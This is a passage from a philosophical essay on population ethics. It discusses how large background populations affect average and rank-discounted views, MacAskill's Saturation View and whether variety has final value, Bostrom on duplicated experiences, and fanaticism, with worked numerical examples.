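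Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted rule is an exception, because a large background population makes it more extreme. Suppose β = ½ and at least ten background people live at 100. The rule then ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. With twenty such background people, adding one person at 99.9 lowers the score by more than any number of newcomers at 1,000 could restore. This is because the person at 99.9 moves everyone at 100 back one rank, while people at 1,000 rank so late that their welfare counts for almost nothing. In the limit, the rule gives absolute priority to the worse off and counts each newcomer below the best-off background person as a loss, which makes it separable, but in a form that few people would accept. Other rank-discounted rules, whose weights never fall below some positive number, approach the total view instead, provided no newcomer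 is worse off than the worst-off background person.

### How many lives are in the background?

The results matter in practice only if there are enough unaffected lives. Fewer than 10¹⁰ people are alive today, and about 10¹¹ have ever lived. Other animals are far more numerous. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

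Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. Counting each mammal as a fiftieth of a person reduces the first figure to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. The background remains even if we ignore the past entirely. Our choices may change which wild animals are born over the next century, but they probably have little effect on how many live at each welfare level, and these animals include at least 10¹² mammals.

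If these animals make up most of the background, b is probably close to 0, and may be slightly negative, because most of them die young. Civilisations elsewhere could make the background far larger, since the universe is at least a hundred times the size of the part we could ever reach. But nobody knows whether such civilisations exist, or whether life in them is wonderful or dreadful.

### What the background does to arguments from scale

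Philosophers who argue that humanity's survival matters greatly often point to how many people might live in the future. On an additive view, if those lives count as gains, the sacrifice worth making to secure them grows in proportion to their number. The average view seems to block this argument, because extra people can raise an average only by a limited amount.

Tarsney and Thomas test this with an example. Ten billion people are alive at welfare 1, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from living at welfare 2. Roughly 10¹⁷ people would live if the population stayed at its present size as long as the Earth is habitable. Background welfare averages 0. They calculate how much of its average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk slightly.

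| View | Background population | Sacrifice worth making to cut the risk by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 0.000000002 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Critical level 0 | any size | 0.02 |

A sacrifice of 0.02 is 2 per cent of everyone's welfare, which is a lot for such a small reduction in risk. With a background of 10²⁰, the average view requires as large a sacrifice as the critical-level view.

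In the second row, our choices affect most of the lives that will ever exist. The background is a thousand times the size of the present generation but only a ten-thousandth of the possible future. The sacrifice required under the average view is two thousand times what it would be with no background, but making the future ten times larger would barely change it, because the gain n(w − b)/(N + n) is close to its maximum, w − b, once n is much larger than N. One estimate allows for 10⁵² lives if humanity spread through space and created digital minds. Earth's past animals would then be a negligible fraction of the total, so the average view would match an additive view about humanity's long-term future only if still larger populations existed elsewhere.

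Those populations might also reverse the conclusion. Suppose distant civilisations have an average welfare of 10 and ours would average 8. On the average view, our survival would then make the universe worse, and a larger human future would make it worse still. So the argument from scale can apply on the average view, but for the largest possible futures it depends on distant populations whose welfare we know almost nothing about.

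### Uncertainty about the size of the world

Tarsney and Thomas's result covers risky choices only when a large background is certain to exist. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney describes a different problem, which arises when the size of the background is uncertain. Suppose Ava, an average utilitarian, gives a one-in-a-billion probability to solipsism, the hypothesis that only one mind exists, and otherwise believes there are 10¹⁸ welfare subjects. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. The generous option almost certainly does a million times more good, adding 10⁻¹² to the average. But if only Ava exists, the selfish option adds one unit to the average. The selfish option's expected value is therefore about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times that of the generous option.

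Ava could ignore probabilities as low as one in a billion, but less exotic doubts have the same effect. Suppose she gives 1 per cent credence to a universe that will only ever contain 10²⁰ subjects and 99 per cent to one that will contain 10⁵⁰. Even after allowing for her credences, a given gain in welfare matters 10²⁸ times more in the smaller universe, so she should act almost entirely as though she lived there. The average view therefore gives most weight to the hypotheses on which the world is smallest, where it is least likely to behave like an additive view. Thomas has suggested ranking gambles by expected total welfare divided by expected population size. This solves Ava's problem but can favour a gamble that leads to a lower average however things turn out.

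### Does a large background make holism idle?

Even when a holistic rule comes to behave additively, facts about other people determine which additive view it resembles. Someone who accepts a critical-level view directly has to choose the critical level on moral grounds. On the average view, astronomers and zoologists could discover that level, and other people could manipulate it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy. By creating an astronomical number of lives near welfare 0 and sending proof of this, the Andromedans could make the people of the Milky Way act like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since almost everyone is open to some kind of exploitation. But it does show that the Egyptology objection still applies in a large world, because the average welfare of distant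 lives can determine whether our survival is good or bad, even though the details of each life no longer matter much.

These results are about rules that use only a list of welfare levels. A view that adds value for friendships or other relationships between pairs of people need not come to resemble one of those additive rules, however many strangers exist. If two people here become friends, their friendship has the same value whether the rest of the universe is empty or full, because distant strangers have no relationship with either of them. Variety is a harder case. If a new kind of life is valuable partly because it is unlike any other, a civilisation we will never meet could make it less valuable by already containing such lives.

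## Is variety good in itself?

A distant civilisation could make a new kind of life less valuable here only if variety has final value. In Forethought's April 2026 statement of the Saturation View, MacAskill argued that it does, starting from two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives, and they differ so much in body, personality, interests and achievements that near-duplicates are rare. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity contains the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same events.

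MacAskill thinks Variety is the better world. Chisholm similarly preferred a painting and a piece of music to two matching paintings, but his preference concerned one person's experiences, whereas each person in Variety lives only one of its lives.

### The proof that the copies are better

Almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept two principles, Pareto and anonymity, that together imply MacAskill is wrong. In Forethought's version, anonymity makes two worlds equally good if they contain the same number of people at each welfare level, even if they contain different people living different kinds of lives. It therefore covers more than exchanges of welfare levels within one group.

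A case with three people is enough to show how the proof works. Variety* is an intermediate world.

| World | Lives | Welfare levels |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | all different | 8, 9, 10 |
| Variety* | the same people and kinds of life as in Variety, each as good as the best | 10, 10, 10 |
| Homogeneity | three copies of the best life | 10, 10, 10 |

1. Variety* contains the same people as Variety. Two of them are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
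2. Variety* and Homogeneity each contain three people at 10, so by anonymity they are equally good.
3. Whatever is exactly as good as Variety* must also be better than Variety. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

Someone who values variety can accept that Variety* is better than Variety, since the lives in it differ from one another just as much. They will deny that Homogeneity is as good as Variety*, which means giving up anonymity. But giving up anonymity isn't enough if the people in Variety could each have lived the copied life instead. Homogeneity could then contain those same people, all at least as well off as they are in Variety, and it would be better than Variety by Pareto alone. So a defender of Variety must also reject Pareto or deny that anyone could remain the same person while living such a different life.

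### Why copying makes the choice practical

No society has faced a clear-cut choice between these worlds. Institutions that enforced uniformity have also tended to make people worse off, so there was little need to ask whether uniformity was bad in itself. Digital minds, meaning conscious computer programs, would change this if they are possible. A civilisation could search many designs for the mind that gets the most welfare from a given amount of energy and hardware, then run as many exact copies as its resources allowed.

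The total view favours a monoculture even if the best design is only slightly more efficient than the others. Suppose one design yields 10 units of welfare per unit of energy and another yields 9.9. With 1,000 units of energy, running only the better design produces 10,000 units of welfare, while dividing the energy equally produces 9,950. Forethought calls this the monoculture problem and thinks that nearly all existing theories of population ethics share it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether many different designs might be equally efficient. If they were, variety would be permissible on the total view, but no better than a monoculture.

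Efficiency may also favour copies over new minds. A commenter on the online essay *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that running another copy of an existing mind might be 10,000 times more efficient than creating a new one, because the computer already has the existing mind's parameters in memory.

### Plenitude

The idea that a good world contains many kinds of things goes back at least to Plato's *Timaeus*. There, the maker of the world is good, and so free from envy, and wants everything to be as much like himself as possible. After creating the immortal beings, he tells the lesser gods to make the mortal ones, because the world would be incomplete without every kind of living creature. In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the historian Arthur Lovejoy traced the influence of this idea and named it the principle of plenitude. He used the name both for the claim that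 every genuine possibility must be realised and for the claim that "the world is the better, the more things it contains". Aristotle disagreed with Plato, since he thought that something could be possible and never exist.

Leibniz believed that God had created the best of all possible worlds, and that such a world would combine simple laws with the greatest richness of phenomena. He thought that multiplying one thing, however fine, was a kind of poverty, and gave the example of a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

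This history gives MacAskill less support than its length suggests. Plato and Leibniz started from the varied, imperfect world around them and looked for a reason why a perfect maker would produce it. Plato's maker also wants every kind of creature, whereas MacAskill's claim covers only excellent lives. A thousand copies of Virgil make a poor library because a reader would want other books. Leibniz's God can survey creation as a reader surveys a library, but without a God it is unclear who would miss the lives that Homogeneity leaves out.

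### The case for variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or creative insight far more wonderful than anything people have experienced so far, and a second moment that is very slightly better and uses the same resources. A civilisation that aims only to maximise total welfare would produce the second moment over and over, and nobody would ever experience the first. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss.

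JKM, a commenter on the Forethought essay, reversed the example by imagining two tortures, one slightly worse than the other. JKM would rather have the milder torture every time than alternate between them, and suspects that we like variety only because we have so often enjoyed it. MacAskill could answer the reversed case by saying that variety among evils makes a world worse, but JKM's suspicion about the source of the preference is harder to dismiss.

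MacAskill also appeals to choices within a single life. Suppose you could live for an extraordinarily long time and either relive your best possible moment endlessly or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He expects most people to choose variety, even if the repeated moment would never bore them. He extends this to populations using C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare's idea that an impartial judge should ask which world would be best for someone who had to live every life in it. In Homogeneity, that person would live the same life again and again.

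However, nobody in Homogeneity remembers living anyone else's life. *Population ethics and the value of variety* therefore tests the comparison by adding amnesia. Eating the same ice cream twice, with no memory of the first time, seems about twice as good as eating it once. This is less clear for a great film. But it seems horrible for a musician to write a song, forget it and write the same song again. The essay concludes that some pleasures add value each time they recur, while creations and discoveries must differ for their value to add up. If that is right, Homogeneity wastes creative lives in particular, because every composer in it writes the same music.

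The comparison with a single life can also favour uniformity. Many people want some things, such as their religion, to stay the same throughout their lives. Another commenter on the essay points out that if we should choose for a population as one person would choose for a long life, it might be better for everyone to have the same religion.

MacAskill's other examples are works of art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and each further replica seems to add less. Reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. Perhaps lives and experiences are similar. But the original *David* also has a history that its replicas lack, because Michelangelo carved it. Copies of a person have no such lack, since each copy falls in love and struggles with a problem first-hand. Novelty also doesn't always seem valuable. JKM doesn't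 see why it would matter if a polar bear took a route that no polar bear had taken before, when this made no difference to anyone's welfare.

### Usefulness and hedging

A sceptic can explain why people prefer Variety without supposing that variety has final value. Variety is usually useful, and people may still find it appealing in imaginary cases where it is not. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* develops this thought using Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. Humboldt argued that people need a variety of situations to develop their abilities. Mill argued that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit whom, so a society finds out which lives are desirable by permitting "experiments in living", and picking one life to copy would end those experiments early.

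That is a good reason not to create anything like Homogeneity, but it doesn't explain why Homogeneity would still be worse if the experiments were complete and the copied life had turned out best.

The preference for variety could instead be a hedge against being wrong about value. Suppose we think there is a 60 per cent chance that only pleasure matters and a 40 per cent chance that only achievement does. A life devoted to whichever one matters is worth 10, and a life devoted to the other is worth 0. A future containing only lives of pleasure has an expected value of 6 per life, but a 40 per cent chance of being worthless. An equal mixture is certain to be worth an average of 5 per life. Hedging therefore means giving up some expected value for safety, and someone who maximises expected value would still choose the future containing only lives of pleasure.

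Homogeneity still seems worse to MacAskill after he allows for usefulness and hedging. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on the Forethought essay, thinks such judgements count the same loss twice, because the welfare levels in Homogeneity already include any harm that sameness does to the people living there. Lammens adds that we can't really imagine an experience that never becomes boring, because nothing in human life is like that. This makes the preference for Variety weaker evidence than it first seems. But it doesn't show that the preference is mistaken, since someone could fully accept the stated welfare levels and still regret the lives that nobody gets to live.

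### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is the better world. He objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. In the three-person case, one person falls from 10 to 9 and another from 10 to 8, and neither they nor anyone else gains from the universe being more varied. Thornley cites a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the question about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

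Replying to comments on the Forethought essay, MacAskill says that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the world, not in benefits to its inhabitants. He adds that the final value of nature, art or knowledge conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. This is a good reply to people who believe in those other values, but some of Thornley's allies don't believe in them.

*The reified referent* (2026) rejects the final value of variety, along with that of truth and biodiversity. It describes two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one being has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In a second world, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so each being is indifferent between the worlds, but someone who values variety in itself has to prefer the world with the massage. According to the essay, this preference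 makes sense only from a viewpoint above both rooms, which nobody occupies.

A commenter replied that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either, so adding up welfare also requires a view from outside. The essay answers that a sum counts only what somebody feels, whereas valuing variety means discounting one being's joy because of a relation that nobody feels. This difference is real, but the same objection applies to valuing equality. If the two beings have welfare 2 and 10 in one world and 6 each in another, neither of them feels the inequality. Anyone who still prefers the equal world already accepts that a pattern nobody feels can affect a world's value.

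MacAskill's other reply compares people to the moments of a life. Someone who chooses a varied life leaves many of its moments less good than they could have been, but this is no objection to the choice, because the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, he argues, the people in Variety have no complaint for the same reason. But a varied life is good for the person who lives it, and nobody lives all the lives in Variety. A rescue case from the discussion of *Population ethics and the value of variety* illustrates the difference. If we can save either eleven identical people or ten different ones, the eleven can argue that there are more of them. One person who unknowingly lived the same life eleven times might have reason to regret the repetition, but eleven people who each live it once do not.

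Thornley's objection also assumes that people don't care about variety for its own sake, but some do. One commenter on *The reified referent* would volunteer for a less perfect life so that the universe contained something different. If getting what one wants is part of welfare, such people might benefit from living in Variety. MacAskill suggests that variety could then resemble a public good. If each person chose separately, they might all choose the same best life, even though they would all prefer an arrangement in which different groups lived differently.

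### Relationships with people unlike oneself

Perhaps we dislike Homogeneity because we suspect that its inhabitants would be worse off than MacAskill says. Suppose relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship with a copy of yourself is worth less than one with somebody different. Then, as a commenter on MacAskill's replies points out, filling the universe with copies of one person would not produce the most welfare, so believers in the total view would have no reason to do it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that the people in Homogeneity would be badly deceived. Each would seem to remember the friends of the best-off person in Variety, but those friends would never have existed. On a desire or objective-list theory, this would make their lives much worse.

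These objections show that Homogeneity may be impossible at the welfare levels MacAskill stipulates. They don't solve the monoculture problem, because a civilisation could find the best possible community or planet and copy that instead. The inhabitants of each copy would have real friends who were unlike them. The commenter who raised the point about relationships doesn't find this obviously worse than a more varied universe. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, by contrast, holds that it is hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one, but that a hundred interestingly different universes would be far more appealing. Copied planets are a better test of MacAskill's claim than copied people, because loneliness and deception no longer affect the answer.

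The answer may also depend on how much variety the copied unit already contains. Another reader of the newsletter imagines a life that includes friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship, art and moral effort, and asks how bad it would be to copy that life endlessly. The universe would then contain plenty of art, but no painter who lived like a monk and devoted a lifetime to one style. Unless that omission matters, a small number of rich lives might provide all the variety worth having. If it does matter, we need some reason not to value every trivial variation as well.

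### Do duplicates add experience?

So far we have assumed that each copy of a person has their own experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether this is true when two brains are in exactly the same state. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, there are then two experiences that feel exactly alike. According to Unification, there is a single experience with two brains underlying it.

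Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so a hedonist would have no moral reason not to do it. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggested when Bostrom was writing. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did, so under Unification nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure. A person's brain might even stop producing experience on entering a state that already existed in a distant galaxy.

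He also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some observers mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. If the true temperature is 2.7, such mistakes are rare, so a measurement of 2.7 supports that figure. But if identical experiences counted only once, correct measurements would be no more common than mistaken ones, and we could not learn the temperature from them in this way.

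Zuboff (1990) defends the opposite view in *One Self*. He imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that one person occupies both places and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this puzzle is about personal identity, and that there are two brains throughout, each with its own stream of experience, regardless of which person is which.

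Counting experiences could be harder for digital minds. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer in two and putting insulation between the halves. Once the halves can operate independently, one mind has become two. He argues that some intermediate cases involve a fractional number of identical experiences. A civilisation of copies might therefore need to know how its computers were built to work out how much experience they contain.

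None of this settles how much value a copy adds. A participant in the discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people who value copies less partly believe in Unification or think that two identical experiences exist but are not twice as valuable as one. These positions have different implications for adding a few lives with equal welfare.

| View | First life | Exact copy | Copy with one trivial difference |
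|---|---|---|---|
| Total view with Duplication | full value | full value | full value |
| Total view with Unification | full value | no value | full value |
| Saturation View | full value | almost full value | almost full value |

MacAskill considered basing the Saturation View on Unification but decided against it. Combined with the total view, Unification would imply that we should create a future with little variety, containing a vast number of almost identical lives that might differ only in the colour of a background object.

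Bostrom's argument from an infinite universe is still a problem for the Saturation View, even if every copy has its own experiences. A commenter on MacAskill's replies objects that if the universe already contains infinitely many experiences of every kind, and near-duplicates add less and less value, then a new joy may add nothing to the value of the world, even though somebody feels it.

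## How would a value function that rewards variety work?

How much a new joy adds to a world that already contains similar ones depends on the exact form of the value function. Forethought's April 2026 essay gives the Saturation View in full, along with a simplified version that we can calculate by hand. MacAskill had earlier tried "similarity-based discounting", but he says in replies to comments on the essay that it had serious problems. He and Tarsney plan a joint academic paper, but in October 2026 Forethought's online announcement of the view still described the paper as forthcoming, so the essay remains the fullest statement. MacAskill warns that the essay probably contains errors and that the finished version will differ from it.

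### A map of possible experiences

The view starts with a space of types, which are qualitative kinds of experience. Types differ in features such as emotional tone, complexity, content and the senses involved. Two experiences of the same type can be good to different degrees, because welfare is not part of the type.

The distance d between two types is smaller the more alike they are, and the measure μ gives each region of the space a size. MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each experience sends current to the light above its own type and to the lights nearby. Each extra unit of current brightens a light by less than the one before, and no light can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world containing only good experiences is the total brightness of the wheel.

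In the formal version, an experience of type t and welfare u lights another point s with a strength that depends on the weight

σ(t, s) = κ(d(t, s) / R(u)).

R(u) is the experience's reach, which may be greater for better experiences. The function κ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. Adding up all the good experiences in the world gives the positive intensity at s:

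I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) · σ(tᵢ, s).

The function f turns welfare into intensity, and by default f(u) = u. A saturation function φ then turns intensity into illumination:

L⁺(s) = φ(I⁺(s)).

This function starts at 0 and keeps rising towards 1, but more and more slowly. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, with the size of their negative welfare in place of u, to give L⁻(s). The value of the world is

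V = ∫ C(s) · L⁺(s) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) · L⁻(s) dμ(s),

where the cap C(s) is the amount of value available at s when it is fully lit. The caps must add up to a finite total over the whole map.

MacAskill calls every value function of this form a lumination view. The Saturation View adds two restrictions. The first is that no single type can light up more than part of the map, however many copies of it exist, and the part it leaves dark always contains at least some fixed amount of value. The second, which MacAskill calls "low-welfare confinement", is that worlds made up only of barely good experiences must fall short of what better experiences can achieve. The same formulas could apply to whole lives, but he leans towards applying them to experiences or other "welfare-events", such as the satisfaction of a desire.

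### A version with nine cells

MacAskill's simplified version has nine types in a three-by-three grid. Experiences in the eight outer cells have a welfare of at least 0.01 or at most −0.01, while those in the centre fall between these levels. An outer experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A central experience illuminates only the centre. Every cap is 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

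In his example, a world contains two red experiences at welfare 3 and 5, a purple one at 6 and a turquoise one at −4. Suppose red is the top left corner, purple is next to it in the middle of the top row, and turquoise is the bottom right corner. Red's total welfare of 8 is split equally among four cells, giving each 2. Purple's 6 is split among six cells, including those four, giving each 1. Four cells therefore have a positive intensity of 3, which contributes 0.75 each, and two have an intensity of 1, which contributes 0.5 each. The positive illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Turquoise gives four cells a negative intensity of 1 each, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

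| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A monoculture always scores below 6 on this grid, because no type lights more than six cells and each cell is worth less than 1. If 6,000 units of welfare all go to purple, each of its six cells has an intensity of 1,000 and the world is worth 5.994. Dividing the same welfare equally among the eight outer types lights all nine cells and makes the world worth 8.985. More welfare would bring this varied world closer to 9.

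Mixing types does not always increase value, though. The red and purple experiences in the example have a total welfare of 14 and a positive value of 4. If all 14 units were purple, each of six cells would have an intensity of about 2.33, and the value would be 4.2. Red adds no new cells to the pattern because its light falls only on cells that purple also reaches. Dividing the 14 units between the middle cells of the top and bottom rows, which are further apart, gives a value of about 5.33. Position also matters, since a corner type can never contribute as much as 4 by itself, however wonderful its experiences are.

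### The way out of the Mere Addition Paradox

The Saturation View is incompatible with the usual forms of the Pareto principle and anonymity, but it satisfies versions of both that hold types fixed. Under its version of Pareto, one world is better than another if both contain the same experiences, of the same types, and some have higher welfare in the first world while none has lower. Under its version of anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of experiences of each type at each welfare level.

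MacAskill restricts the two steps of the Mere Addition Paradox, adding barely good lives and then equalising everyone's welfare, in the same way.

On the nine-cell grid, suppose the excellent world contains 10⁴⁹ experiences at welfare 10 in each of the eight outer cells. Its value is extremely close to 9. Raising the welfare of those experiences and adding 10¹⁰⁰ experiences at 0.001 in the centre brings the value even closer to 9, so this step holds on the Saturation View. The next step requires an equally varied population made up entirely of barely good experiences, which can't exist on this grid because experiences that mild belong only in the centre. A world of such experiences is worth less than 1, however many there are.

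MacAskill thinks this explains why the paradox seemed convincing. The original principles seem acceptable only if we forget that equalising welfare might also make everyone's experiences alike. He points out that Parfit's example of a repugnant world, in which people eat potatoes and listen to Muzak, contains very little variety.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved other impossibility theorems, and the Saturation View has to give up more to avoid their worst conclusions. One is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world with any number of terrible lives is better than an excellent population if it also contains enough barely good lives. To avoid it, the view gives up the principle that some fixed benefit is large enough to outweigh a small loss to a badly off person, whatever the rest of the world is like. When almost every region of the map is close to saturated, no fixed benefit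 adds much. MacAskill's replacement principle applies only when the benefit falls in a region with enough room left for it to matter.

### Can barely good experiences be confined?

All of this depends on low-welfare confinement. If barely good experiences could occur in every cell of the grid, enough of them would bring every cell as close to full brightness as we like. For any excellent world worth less than 9, some world of barely good experiences would then be better, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return in full.

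MacAskill's first defence is that the map is meant to record only "variety worth having", and our moral judgements determine what that is. If the Repugnant Conclusion seems false, whatever variety exists among barely good experiences must be worth less than the variety in a utopia. He also argues, without mentioning the Repugnant Conclusion, that a future made up only of barely good experiences seems very far from the best possible future because it would contain nothing truly wonderful. That judgement is reasonable, and it supports confinement, which requires only that such a future fall short of the best.

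He also argues that confinement is plausible if the distances measure ordinary similarity. The range of barely good welfare levels is tiny compared with the range above it, so he expects it to contain much less variety. But this doesn't follow if welfare is not part of an experience's type. A narrow band of welfare levels could then include as many kinds of experience as a wide one, just as a narrow band of prices can include as many kinds of goods.

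His other argument is better, though it is also open to doubt. Creative insight, an orgasm or a sense of the sublime cannot be almost neutral, as a bicycle ride can, while few types of experience seem to be *only* ever barely good. But solving an easy crossword clue gives a small flash of insight that is only slightly pleasant. If this is the same type of experience as a scientist's great discovery, insight is not confined to high welfare. If it is a different type, we need a reason to think the two differ in more than welfare.

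Lives that mix great joy and great suffering, which Parfit calls "rollercoaster" lives, are a more serious test. Someone may experience love, insight and awe but also suffer so much that their life is barely worth living overall. If the view counts whole lives, barely good lives can include every type of experience, and it is hard to see why they should occupy only a small part of the map. MacAskill's preferred version avoids this problem by counting experiences separately, but then the joys in a population of rollercoaster lives can cover much of the map.

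The value of a world where every life is barely worth living depends on how varied its suffering is. Suppose each life contains one joy at 10 and one suffering at −9.995. The joys are spread evenly across the eight outer types, while the suffering is always of the red type. As the population grows, the joys bring the positive value close to 9, but the suffering, confined to the red corner's four cells, subtracts less than 4. The world's value approaches 5, which is more than any number of purely joyful red experiences would produce. On a map where each type covers only a tiny region, the uniform suffering would subtract almost nothing. If the suffering were as varied as the joy, the two totals would nearly cancel.

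MacAskill accepts that his preferred version implies a Repugnant Conclusion with rollercoaster lives, but it doesn't seem repugnant to him, and he is commissioning research into whether most people agree. A commenter on the Forethought announcement suggests that if consciousness depends only on computation, there may be no limit to how complicated, and therefore how distinctive, an experience can be. A world could then contain endless unique experiences that combine joy and misery in almost equal amounts. The commenter thinks the value of these experiences would add up without diminishing and lead to the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

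That goes too far, because the caps limit the total value of all types, however many there are. MacAskill would also count the joy and the misery as separate experiences, as he does with an insight during a headache. But a finite total doesn't rule out the mixed experiences beating a particular utopia, since they need only cover more of the map than it does.

### How far do other people's lives matter?

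A view that values variety can't be separable, because whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives exist. MacAskill considers this a strength, and argues that the Saturation View violates separability less severely than its rivals do. If two populations contain completely different kinds of lives, their values add up, and neither population affects how we should rank changes to the other. On a variable-value view, the values of almost no two populations add up this way.

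The nine-cell version satisfies this principle only because the principle never applies to it. Every outer type lights the centre, so no two populations light entirely separate regions. A single red experience at welfare 4 is worth 2, as is one in the opposite corner, but together they are worth about 3.67 because they share the centre. A realistic map needs far more cells for the principle to be useful.

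MacAskill therefore proposes "tiny reach", meaning that one experience lights only a minute fraction of the map. He thinks a nearly ideal world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so the map should have at least that many cells. Aliens whose experiences are unlike ours would then have no effect on the value of our choices, and the ancient Egyptians would affect it only if we were thinking of creating lives very similar to theirs. MacAskill finds it natural to think that if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, creating something new would be more valuable than creating another replica.

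He also proposes "soft saturation", under which near-duplicates count almost fully until there are a great many of them. The function φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k) has this property when k is large. With k = 10, illumination at x = 0.5 is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line, whereas the nine-cell function is already a third below it. Alternatively, it might take 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to the limit.

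Earth's past would then hardly matter. Even if each of Tarsney and Thomas's 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals had a hundred million experiences, all of the same type, the total would be far below that number. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well in ordinary conditions but fails in extreme ones. According to the Forethought newsletter, a value function that rewards variety behaves just like the total view at small scales when experiences are diverse.

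For this to be true, a unit of welfare must produce the same total light wherever it falls. The nine-cell version ensures this by dividing each experience's welfare among the cells it reaches. The general formula does not, so an experience that reaches twice as much of the map as another with the same welfare can count for about twice as much, even in a nearly empty world. MacAskill notes that one could rescale κ to keep the total light constant, though the caps would also have to be fairly even.

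Another drawback of soft saturation is that making the view more like the total view in ordinary conditions also raises the scale up to which monoculture is best. If near-duplicates lose little value until there are about 10³⁶ of them, a civilisation able to create only 10³⁰ experiences would have almost no reason to vary them. Even an experience only 1 per cent more efficient than the others would be the best one to copy.

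The view also escapes the Repugnant Conclusion less fully if each experience has a tiny reach. Suppose each experience can light at most 10⁻²⁴ of the map's total value, and ten billion people with excellent lives have a billion experiences each. Together they can achieve at most 1/100,000 of the maximum. If barely good experiences can together light a thousandth of the map's value, enough of them would be better than all ten billion excellent lives. Confinement guarantees only that *some* utopia is better than every world of barely good experiences. For a utopia of ten billion people to be better than all of those worlds, barely good experiences would have to be confined to at most 1/100,000 of the map's value, which is a much stricter condition than being confined to a minority of it.

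A more speculative idea in MacAskill's essay might make the remaining violations of separability easier to accept. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, normally with the right kind of cause. If the cause doesn't matter, someone in a distant galaxy with a mind just like mine may be a continuation of me in the way that matters. Near-duplicates would then be partly the same life, and few people insist on separability within a life. But this view of survival is controversial, and two copies who never meet would still each enjoy only their own experiences.

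### Small chances of enormous value

Someone who maximises expected total welfare will give up any guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Philosophers call this implication fanaticism. It follows because total welfare has no upper limit, so a large enough payoff can make up for any reduction in probability.

On the Saturation View, no world can be worth more than a maximum, Vmax. Suppose we can either have an outcome B for certain or take a gamble with probability p of something better and otherwise get nothing, which has value 0. The gamble's expected value is at most p · Vmax. B is therefore better whenever

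p < V(B)/Vmax.

On the nine-cell grid, where Vmax is 9, a guaranteed world worth 6 is better than a gamble between 9 and nothing if the chance of getting 9 is less than two-thirds. The gamble is even worse if failure would bring something terrible instead of nothing.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why avoiding fanaticism is hard. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems sensible. After 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years, and almost certainly dies that night. To avoid this result, we must either refuse some exchange or deny that "better than" is transitive.

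The Saturation View gives a reason to refuse. Suppose every cell of the grid starts with an intensity of 1, and each trade multiplies the intensity by ten but makes success 0.1 per cent less likely.

| Trades | Intensity in each cell | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5000 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 8.1736 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 8.8931 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 8.9641 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 8.9632 |

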